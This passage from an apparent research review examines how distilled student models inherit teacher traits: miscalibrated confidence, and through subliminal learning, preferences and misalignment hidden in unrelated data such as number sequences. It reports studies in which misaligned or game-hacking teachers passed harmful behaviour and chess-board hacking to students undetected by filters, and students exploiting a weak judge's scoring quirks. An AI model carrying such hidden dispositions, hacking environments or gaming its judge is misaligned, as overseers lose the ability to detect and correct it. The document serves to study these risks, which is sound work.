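On some group of questions the true answer is yes 80% of the time, and the teacher always says yes with 95% confidence. A student that can't tell these questions apart must give them all the same probability of yes, $\pi$. If the labels give yes an average probability of $t$, the student's cross-entropy is

$$-t\log\pi - (1-t)\log(1-\pi).$$

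Its slope is $-t/\pi + (1-t)/(1-\pi)$, which is zero only at $\pi = t$. So the student learns the average label.

| Training labels | Student's confidence in yes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's hard labels | 100% | 20 points |
| Teacher's soft labels | 95% | 15 points |
| Equal mix of soft labels and true labels | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| True labels | 80% | 0 |

All four students answer yes every time and are right 80% of the time, so accuracy can't distinguish them. As with the blended labels in pretraining, the imitation weight sets the fraction of the teacher's error that the student inherits, so a student trained on the equal mix inherits half of the teacher's 15 points of excess confidence.

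Hard labels add to the student's misplaced confidence only if they are always the teacher's top answer. If a developer instead samples each label from the teacher's probabilities, a teacher that gives "yes" a 95% probability will produce "yes" labels about 95% of the time, and the student will learn that same probability.

Averaging also removes confidence errors that have no pattern. Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 80% on every question, but the teacher assigns 99% to a random half of the questions and 61% to the rest. The teacher is off by 19 points on every question, but its average label is 80%, so its student is perfectly calibrated. This result depends on the loss. With reverse KL, which is common in on-policy distillation, the student would learn 92.6% instead, because that loss averages the teacher's log-odds rather than its probabilities.

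The rule assumes plenty of data, training to the end, and a student that can't tell the questions apart. When data is limited, true labels can mislead the student more than the teacher does. If the true answer is yes 80% of the time, there is an 11% chance that ten examples will all be labeled yes, and a student trained on them would learn to give yes a probability of 100%. Early stopping can produce good calibration by luck, since a student that starts at 50% passes through the correct 80% on its way to 95%.

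A student that can tell the yes questions from the no questions can become underconfident even though its teacher is overconfident. When trained on an equal mix of soft and true labels, it learns to answer yes with 97.5% confidence where yes is correct. Where no is correct, the average label for yes is 47.5%, so it answers no with 52.5% confidence. It is always right, but its average confidence is only 88.5%.

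### Soft and hard labels in practice

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) compares language models trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's full probabilities, with models trained on hard labels, which are only the teacher's top choice for each token. The teachers came in seven sizes and were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Students with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when trained on soft labels, but overconfident when trained on hard ones. The overconfident students' confidence did match how often they agreed with the teacher's top choice, which is what they were trained to predict. More training text improved calibration with soft labels and worsened it with hard labels, as the averaging rule predicts. But the students were small and the teachers well calibrated, so the experiment does not cover a weak or overconfident teacher.

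Some of the teachers among Kim and colleagues' image classifiers were overconfident, but none was clearly weaker than its student. The loss weighted the teacher at 0.9 and the true labels at 0.1. In half of the runs, they first softened the teacher with a temperature of 1.5. The table shows the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins, in percentage points.

| Model pair | Teacher | Teacher's overconfidence | Student's overconfidence | Student's accuracy |
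|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | Original | 9.3 | 16.9 | 72.69 |
| | Softened | 1.2 | 8.5 | 73.66 |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | Original | 11.2 | 11.1 | 75.33 |
| | Softened | 2.4 | 2.9 | 75.85 |

When the teacher was softened, the student's overconfidence fell by about as much as the teacher's in both pairs (8.4 points for the student against 8.1 for the teacher in the first, and 8.3 against 8.8 in the second). Nothing else about the training changed, so this is good evidence that the teacher's confidence caused part of the student's. But the first student was still 8.5 points overconfident with an almost perfectly calibrated teacher, so a large part of its overconfidence did not come from the teacher's.

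Changing the training inputs may also help keep a student from inheriting its teacher's overconfidence. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), image models learned from a teacher's predictions on *mixup* images, which are blends of two photographs. Well-calibrated teachers produced well-calibrated students, and the student of an overconfident teacher was as accurate as the teacher but better calibrated.

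### Students that exaggerate

According to the averaging rule, a student trained only on soft labels should end up as confident as its teacher. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found a regular departure from this. For each input, they compared the log-odds that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's preferred answer, then fitted a line to the results. A slope above 1 means that the student exaggerates differences in the teacher's log-odds. With a slope of 1.2, for example, a difference of 1 between two inputs in the teacher's log-odds becomes 1.2 in the student's.

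In 18 experiments on images, they fitted the line to the quarter of inputs on which the teacher was least confident. The slope on test data was above 1 in all 18, ranging from 1.03 to 1.60. Here exaggeration mostly meant *lower* confidence, because the student was usually even less sure than the teacher. In 12 experiments on text, they fitted it to the quarter of inputs on which the teacher was most confident, where a steeper line can mean even higher confidence. The slope was above 1 in 7 of the 12, but two of those slopes were only 1.01 and 1.02.

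Their explanation also accounts for why a student can surpass a teacher of the same size. As in the analysis of early stopping, a linear model learns a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of a pattern with prominence $\psi$ after training for time $t$. The student learns that fraction of what the teacher learned, so the two fractions multiply. If both train for $t = 5$, the teacher learns 99.3% of a pattern with $\psi = 1$ and the student learns 98.7%. For a pattern with $\psi = 0.1$, the teacher learns 39% and the student 15%. The student therefore relies even more than its teacher on prominent patterns, and fits the oddities of individual examples less.

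Nagarajan and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in an image dataset. The teacher had low confidence in the false labels, and the student had even less. The student's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 69.8% for the teacher, which had the same architecture. So the tendency that lowered the student's confidence in the false labels also made it more accurate.

These slopes compare the student with the teacher, not with the truth, so they don't show whether calibration improved. In several of the image experiments, the inputs on which the student was less confident were roughly those that at least one of the two models got wrong. This is a hopeful sign, because lower confidence is often appropriate on such inputs.

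### When the teacher is weaker

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested teachers that really were weaker than their students. Small GPT-2 and Pythia language models taught larger ones to predict which of two chatbot replies people judged less harmful. The smallest teachers were right 91% to 92% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 5 points.

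Larger students had higher expected calibration error (ECE). When Yao and colleagues trained them for longer on the smallest teachers' labels, the students imitated the teacher more closely, and both their accuracy and their ECE fell towards the teacher's. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its teacher. The weak teacher in these runs was better calibrated than the students, so they can't have copied their extra miscalibration from it. Because longer training lowered ECE along with accuracy, a developer who stops when accuracy is highest may get a worse-calibrated model than one who trains for longer.

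Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem that, for yes/no questions, bounds the difference between the student's ECE and the teacher's by $\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$, where $d$ is the average forward KL between them. Even where the bound holds, it is loose. In the 80/95 example, with the teacher at 95% and the student at 80%, the KL is 0.094, so the bound is 30 points, while the actual difference is 15.

The bound can also fail when the two models group the questions differently. Suppose half the answers are yes and the teacher always gives yes a probability of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. A student gives yes 51% when the answer is yes and 49% when it is no. The KL is only 0.0002, so the theorem would allow an ECE of at most 1.4 points. But the student is always right with 51% confidence, so its ECE is 49 points. A student can therefore stay very close to a well-calibrated teacher and still be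 badly calibrated, because it is right far more often than its probabilities imply.

These experiments do not show what happens when the weak teacher is badly overconfident. The averaging rule predicts that a student trained long enough on soft labels would become as overconfident as the teacher, and that a student trained on hard labels would become more so.

### Confidence that a model states in words

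When a teacher model writes "Confidence: 0.95", the student learns to imitate the number like any other text. It learns to write the teacher's figures whether or not they match how often the student is right.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied whether a student inherits misplaced confidence in on-policy distillation. Their teacher was the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, rather than a weaker model. A teacher with the solution in its prompt is justified in being nearly certain, but the student learns the same certainty without the solution.

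Their remedy changes only the confidence figures. The student attempts each question several times, with eight attempts being enough, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct answers then replaces the stated confidence in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt, and distillation continues as usual. Each cell in the table shows average stated confidence followed by accuracy, in percent.

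| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 38.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 69.9 / 70.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 52.9 / 44.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 89.1 / 72.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse, but in their own figures the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all four cases, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. A second distillation method gave the same pattern. The stronger evidence of harm is in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the model's stated confidence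 was now almost always near 100%. With corrected confidence, that chance rose to 55.5%. But ordinary distillation improved this measure for Olmo on tool use.

A student that copies a weaker teacher's confidence could end up underconfident. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and accurately reports 70% confidence, a student that copies that figure but is right 85% of the time will be underconfident by 15 points. A well-calibrated teacher therefore doesn't ensure a well-calibrated student if the student surpasses it, because confidence should match the accuracy of the model giving the answer.

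The question is still open for AI agents that carry out long tasks. A review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), found no study that measured whether a student agent's confidence matches its chance of completing a whole task. The student makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it reaches different situations, where the teacher's confidence may be a poor guide.

Models also express doubt in passing, with remarks such as "wait, let me check". *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that students wrote fewer of these remarks as the teacher's prompt became more informative. Their accuracy on maths fell, although earlier work had found gains in science, tool use and coding from the same kind of training.

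Training on confidently worded solutions can harm a model even when every solution is correct. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), five models trained on 800 of their own correct solutions, written after they were told not to express doubt. All five then did worse on a 30-question maths exam, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. They also corrected their own mistakes less often. These results are compared with the same models before this training, so further training on a small dataset, rather than the missing doubt, could explain some of the drop.

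### Sharper predictions

Several ways of overcoming a weak teacher's mistakes make the student more certain. The clearest case is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which puts a weight of up to 0.75 on the student's own answer. At that weight, the label for the answer is $0.75 + 0.25q$, where $q$ is the probability the teacher gives it, so the label is at least 75% however hard the question is. If the student matches its labels but is right on only 60% of some group of difficult questions, it will be overconfident by at least 15 points on that group.

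In the 80/95 example, the same loss raises the student's confidence from 95% to 98.75% while its accuracy stays at 80%. Even when the loss raises accuracy, it can make the student worse at estimating its chance of being right. The training target implies this decline in calibration, but its actual size depends on how closely the student fits the labels.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without a teacher. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a reward based only on correctness is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. A control student trained with such a reward might therefore be overconfident too.

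### Recalibrating on true labels

A developer with some true labels can adjust the student's confidence after training. In the 80/95 example, the student's odds for yes are 19 to 1 and should be 4 to 1. A temperature of $\log 19/\log 4$, or 2.12, corrects them. This removes all the inherited overconfidence without changing any answers.

Recalibrating with a single temperature works less well if the teacher was overconfident on only some questions. Suppose there is a second group of the same size, on which the student also says yes with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. The best single temperature lowers its confidence to 87.5% on both groups. This matches its overall accuracy, so the ECE is now zero, but the student is still 7.5 points overconfident on the first group and is now 7.5 points underconfident on the second, where its confidence was right before recalibration. As with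 other inherited flaws, the developer needs true labels on the affected questions.

Xi and colleagues cite evidence that the confidence a reasoning model states reflects its willingness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. Rescaling the stated confidence then adjusts the wrong signal, and the adjustment rarely carries over to other kinds of question.

To find a better signal than the model's stated confidence, they trained a linear classifier on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. It used the model's activations just before each answer to predict whether the answer would be right. For Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on new trivia questions was 1.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the model's stated confidence. On questions about less familiar people, places and things, the classifier's ECE was 1.4 points, compared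 with 52.9 for stated confidence.

To put this signal into words, Xi and colleagues had the model write 20 answers to each training question and replaced the stated confidence with the classifier's estimate. For example, when the model wrongly answered "York" with a confidence of 85, they changed the figure to 66 and left the reasoning alone. They then trained an earlier version of the same model on the answers whose wording still fitted the new number. After training, the ECE of its stated confidence was 2.4 points on trivia, down from 17.8 for the original model, and averaged 11.3 on three other sets of factual questions, down from 54.2.

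A student trained without the replacement figures remained almost as badly calibrated as the original model. Since it had the same starting point as the student trained with them, this is good evidence that a student inherits stated confidence from the numbers in its training text, and that changing those numbers can remove most of the problem. Training with the replacement figures also worked better than ordinary recalibration of the original model's figures. The teacher was again not weaker than the student.

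The remaining 11.3 points should concern anyone supervising a model stronger than themselves, because confidence matters most on questions people can't check, where true labels are hardest to get. The trivia-trained classifier still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones on a set of maths problems, but its probabilities were no longer reliable.

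## Preferences, habits and misaligned tendencies

Training that rewards right answers discourages mistakes the student copied from the maths tutor, but not copied habits such as recommending the same textbook, because these don't lower the student's score. The student can therefore become better at maths than the tutor without any pressure to drop the habit.

The score can miss more serious dispositions in the same way. A model that excels at algebra can still give reckless financial advice, and a developer who scores only its algebra will not detect this.

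Experiments since 2025 have shown that the student may pick up such a habit even if we delete every mention of the textbook from the tutor's solutions before training, especially when teacher and student are copies of the same model.

### Traits in unrelated data

The experiment with owls and numbers is the best-known example. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the effect its name in a preprint, and the Nature version followed in 2026. Their method has five steps:

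1. Give a model a trait, either by further training or with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation.
2. Have this teacher write something unrelated, such as continuations of short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that breaks a strict format or refers to the trait.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on what is left.
5. Ask this student about the trait, without the teacher's system prompt.

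Students acquired preferences for several animals and trees in this way. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or maths reasoning instead of numbers.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues took number sequences from a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. In another version, a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Keeping only correct solutions is a good way to stop a student from copying errors, but it did not stop this student from picking up the teacher's misalignment.

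Cloud and colleagues also could not reliably detect the trait by inspecting the data. They tried using language models as classifiers, showing a model many examples in its prompt, and reading many examples themselves.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neutral data can also change a model's preferences. A developer who compared the student only with the untrained model could mistake this change for inheritance from the teacher, so the experiment also needs the control students, whose teacher had no trait prompt.

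In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same effect for cheating, a more complex trait than a favourite animal. They tested this in a chess environment where an AI agent can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They used *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, to make a teacher that tried to hack in nearly every game. Three students then learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences. They hacked in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered teachers, or of teachers steered with random vectors, hacked in at most 7.3%. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games, but all three hacked much more often than the original model.

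*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of training task, but it was uneven. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

### The gradient-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input is.

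Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher, where $\delta$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On some input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One gradient step towards the teacher's output, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by

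$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}(J\delta).$$

The inner product of the two changes is then

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

If the product is positive, the student's change and the teacher's change point less than 90 degrees apart. The product is zero only if the trait makes no difference to the teacher's output on that input. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some objective, such as recommending the textbook, the student's step also makes the student better at that objective, even though its training data contain only numbers.

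This holds for the teacher's change as a whole, but not for every part of it. Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's change is (3, −1), and the output on number lists is the sum of the parameters. The teacher's output is 2 higher than the starting model's, so the student's step is proportional to (2, 2). The dot product of this step and the teacher's change is positive, but the student's second parameter rises while the teacher's fell. A habit that depended only on that parameter would become less like the teacher's. This may be one reason some traits in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* did not pass to the student, or even shifted the other way.

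The theorem's assumptions are also narrow. Real training takes many steps, and a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same parameters as the original model. The theorem gives only the direction of the student's change, not its size, so the effect on behaviour could be negligible. If the student starts from different parameters, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait, and the inequality may not hold.

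*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small image classifier that shows the effect without any language. The network's shared layers feed ten outputs that stand for the digits 0 to 9 and some extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images that are not digits. Afterwards, the student classifies handwritten digits much better than chance. Training on digits had changed the teacher's shared layers, and matching the extra outputs changed the student's shared layers in a similar way.

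The preprint presented a shared starting point as necessary. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the Nature version adds image classifiers that start from different weights and still pass on the ability. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites work by Brockers and colleagues that suggests such classifiers need only compatible output layers. In Nature, Cloud and colleagues limit the effect to models whose base models are the same "or behaviourally matched". That still excludes most pairs of unrelated models, but identical starting weights are not strictly necessary.

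### A direction, an artefact or a pattern in the text

The theorem doesn't explain why a student picks up a fondness for owls in particular, and researchers disagree about what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a single direction in the model's activations. They computed a vector by averaging the difference that a trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model without a trait prompt caused students of that model to acquire the trait.

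The trained students had a closely aligned vector. Resetting a student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait behaviour. This account also predicts which traits will pass to a student. Of the 16 animals tested, four had vectors that, on one model, had no effect on the model's stated favourite when added directly. None of those four preferences passed to a student.

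This is strong causal evidence for simple preferences, but the explanation fits other traits less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they found by training directly on the counting task reached only 48.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. A vector added at one layer therefore reproduces only part of what this student learned.

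Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the training method. *LoRA* saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can use. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for owls at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

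The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% when tested without any system prompt.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) challenges the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although the best rate depends on the rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, low-rank training passed on the trait with 10,000 examples. Higher ranks and full training needed more, up to a million examples for full training. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer when they fully trained a small model with the plainest form of gradient descent, which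 Blank and colleagues had found ineffective.

So subliminal learning can happen without LoRA, although LoRA lets it happen with much less data. This doesn't affect the finding about system prompts, so a developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could still miss an inherited trait.

Sampling can also hide the trait. In one run with full training, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to "cat" rose from the start. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, so the preference was invisible until it was fairly strong.

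Tang and colleagues looked for the signal in the text itself. They measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its answers removed most of the effect. Much of the signal in some small models is therefore a preference for certain numbers, while in other models more of it depends on order and context.

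*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a trait and its numbers is an arbitrary product of the model's weights. Owls, for example, have no natural connection with any number. A student with the same weights can recover the trait from the numbers, but a model with different weights would associate them with something else or with nothing.

Even so, the pattern can be specific enough to identify the teacher's instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for a system prompt under which the original model would best predict the teacher's numbers. With enough data, no prompt can do better on average than the teacher's own, because the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. Their search found the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

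It could also identify the trait in data that had no visible effect on a student. Hu and colleagues then changed how students were trained, for example by updating only the table that turns tokens into vectors, and some students did acquire the trait. So if a student shows no sign of a teacher's preference, that is weak evidence that the data are clean.

These results can be reconciled. A trait changes the statistics of what the teacher writes, and a student with similar weights can often match those statistics by shifping its activations in one direction. LoRA probably makes such a shift easier to learn than many small unrelated changes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 did not acquire a general preference for owls when the system prompt used in training already mentioned them, presumably because the prompt accounted for the pattern in the numbers.

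### Related traits and images

A student may acquire a slightly different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from a list of 30, then measured how much the student's probability of every item on the list rose. When the teacher favoured emerald, the student's probability of "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald".

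In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), at least one other item gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own item still came first in about a quarter of cases, far more often than the one in 30 expected if it had no special advantage. Better evidence that the transfer extends to related traits is that gains were larger within groups of similar items than between groups in all 30 experimental settings. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss a change in a related one.

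Misaligned behaviour also spreads in a structured way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to behave badly on one narrow kind of request, such as financial advice, then trained students on harmless prompts. The students were more misaligned on requests of the same type about other subjects than on other types of request about the same subject. For example, if the teacher had learned to give bad financial advice, bad medical advice was a greater risk than bad summaries of financial news.

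Askin and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which transferred misalignment more strongly than training students to copy the teacher's answers. Checking the training text for signs of the teacher's disposition is even less useful here, because the teacher wrote none of it.

A preference learned from numbers can also affect how a model represents and generates images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a model that reads both text and images. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as slightly more like images of the teacher's trait. When the researchers used a student whose teacher preferred cats to process an image generator's prompts, "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Favourite colours and art styles had almost no effect on the generated images.

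The same study distinguished between passing on a topic and passing on an attitude towards it. One set of teachers had instructions to love cats and another to hate them. When asked what animal they loved, students of the first set named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had learned to bring up cats, but mostly not whether to like them. But students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite. So a trait can change when a student picks it up, and a teacher's dislike may even become a preference.

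### Teachers with different weights

A weaker teacher is often a smaller model, which can't share its starting weights with a larger student, so the theorem's main assumption doesn't hold. In the original experiments, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Dubiński and colleagues found that a Qwen model's answers made almost no difference to letter counting in a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

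Tang and colleagues ran a much larger search, with thousands of students across many training settings. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student. The table shows how common these students were and how many percentage points higher their probabilities were than those of their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them | Largest rise |
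|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance can't explain the results in the lower rows. For models of different sizes, 1,703 students exceeded every control, when more than 401 would have been unlikely if the teacher's trait had no effect. But even among students that showed a rise, it was typically small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would normally avoid. When a weak teacher has different weights from the student and writes only numbers, hidden transfer seems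 possible but usually slight.

On-policy distillation gave more consistent results. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal, then had students learn from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary text that did not mention bears. Students acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it when any of them was the teacher.

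The teacher's token probabilities may explain much of this transfer. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student learns to do the same. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, and almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. Some of the preference still passed when teacher and student were the same model. So between models of different sizes, the student may mostly be copying a bias that is absent from the text but visible in the teacher's probabilities.

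An early version of a model can also serve as a weak teacher. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, and Tang and colleagues gave the preference to versions saved after only 2,000. These teachers passed it to much later versions in all 33 sets of comparisons. When the roles were reversed, the late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to students at 2,000 steps. Further training therefore did not protect the students, and it seems to have made them better at picking up the preference.

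The strength of the teacher's preference did not reliably predict how much of it would pass to the student. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start substantially reduced the transfer, although the teacher remained about as biased. Writing them in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. Two weak teachers that behave alike in tests may therefore affect a student quite differently.

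Open-ended text can pass a bias from one model family to another more easily than numbers can. Jürß and Liò studied datasets of ordinary answers from Gemma, GPT and Qwen models that were biased towards a place, a religion or a politician. Filters had removed explicit references to the subject of the bias, but earlier work had shown that such datasets could still pass the bias to models from other families.

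Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, subtracted the vectors of unbiased answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the words closest to this average. When the unbiased answers came from the same teacher, the 20 closest words included one related to the true subject in 97% of cases and one related to a given wrong subject in 7%. When they didn't know which model had written the data, the figures were 57% and 11%.

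The word choices suggest why another model can learn from such text. When the bias was towards the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's answers favoured words like "telly" and "bloke", and Gemma's favoured "antiques" and "pub". These associations are much the same in any language model, whereas a link between owls and certain numbers may exist in only one. The researchers could detect the bias across a whole dataset, although filters that examined one answer at a time had missed it. Their method identifies the subject of a bias but not whether the text is for or against it, and they tested it only on datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher.

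In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the weak teacher's text is also usually open-ended, such as worked solutions or chat replies. If the maths tutor favours one publisher, its choice of examples and terms might reflect that publisher's books even after a filter has removed every title. Open-ended text is therefore a more plausible route than hidden patterns in numbers for a preference to pass from a weak teacher to a student of another model family.

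### Dispositions that need skill

Some dispositions do not transfer easily, even when the developer wants them to. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to corrections, using training examples from several much larger models.

Measurement errors produced both of the initial apparent gains in a student with 0.6 billion parameters, which were 15.3 points on a programming test and 33.9 on a measure of how well it handled uncertainty. The programming test had cut answers off after 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the student scored 28.0%, below the original model's 36.0%. On the uncertainty measure, the judge had scored the two models under different instructions. Under identical instructions, the student scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original model scored 12.39.

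The student had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider" but not how to find a better answer. When told that its first answer was wrong, it corrected itself 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. Sadasivan found a similar pattern with a larger model and questions about French cooking. The larger model's answers covered 37.9% of the required facts after training, down from 45.2%, although the training examples contained the right facts.

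These students were tiny and their teachers were stronger, so a large student might do better with the same examples. But the result does separate dispositions that require skill from those that don't. A student can completely copy the habit of recommending a textbook by copying the words, while checking a calculation requires the ability to notice a mistake. A careful but weak teacher might therefore pass on careful-sounding language more reliably than actual care, and a judge that looks for cautious phrases could mistake one for the other.

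### Whether a disposition lasts

Few of these studies used a teacher that was clearly weaker than its student. Tang and colleagues' comparisons across model sizes and stages of training are the most direct, but they cover only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Tang and colleagues also didn't train the student to overtake its teacher at a task, so their results show that a weak model can pass a preference to a stronger one, but not that the preference remains after the student improves.

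Training a model directly against a disposition can remove it. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on well-behaved answers to one type of request about one subject. In most cases, this cut misaligned answers to nearly zero on a broad set of questions. Distillation from an aligned teacher also restored alignment. A student's inherited misalignment is therefore not necessarily hard to reverse once a developer knows about it.

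Training on a task reward doesn't counteract a disposition in this way, and none of these experiments added such training afterward to test whether an inherited trait faded. In theory, a habit that doesn't affect the score could even become more common.

The necessary experiment is fairly simple. A developer would give a small model a habit that doesn't affect its score, use it to train a larger model, and then train the larger model on reward alone until it was well ahead of the small one. The control would be an otherwise identical run with a teacher that lacked the habit.

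## When the weaker model is the judge

If the maths tutor marks solutions instead of writing them, the student never sees the textbook recommendation that the tutor puts at the end of its own solutions. The student will learn to add one only if solutions with a recommendation get higher marks.

### Copying and exploiting

In the formula for the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty, a copied flaw comes from the teacher's probabilities. When the weak model is a judge, the student's own starting policy usually replaces those probabilities, and the judge's score replaces the reward.

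A student can learn a habit from a judge that doesn't have it. Suppose the tutor never names a theorem in its own solutions but gives an extra 0.1 to solutions that name one. A student that copied the tutor's solutions would learn not to name theorems. But if it instead starts out naming one in 5% of its right solutions and trains on the tutor's marks with a penalty weight of $b = 0.02$, it ends up naming one in 89% of them. Without the penalty, the odds that a right solution names a theorem keep growing as long as training continues.

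Judging can also let the student learn methods that it would not learn by copying. The tutor almost never tries proof by contradiction, but it may still recognise a sound one. A systematic error can reach the student through either copying or judging. A tutor that believes a 20% rise followed by a 20% cut returns a price to where it began will mark the correct answer, "4% lower", as wrong.

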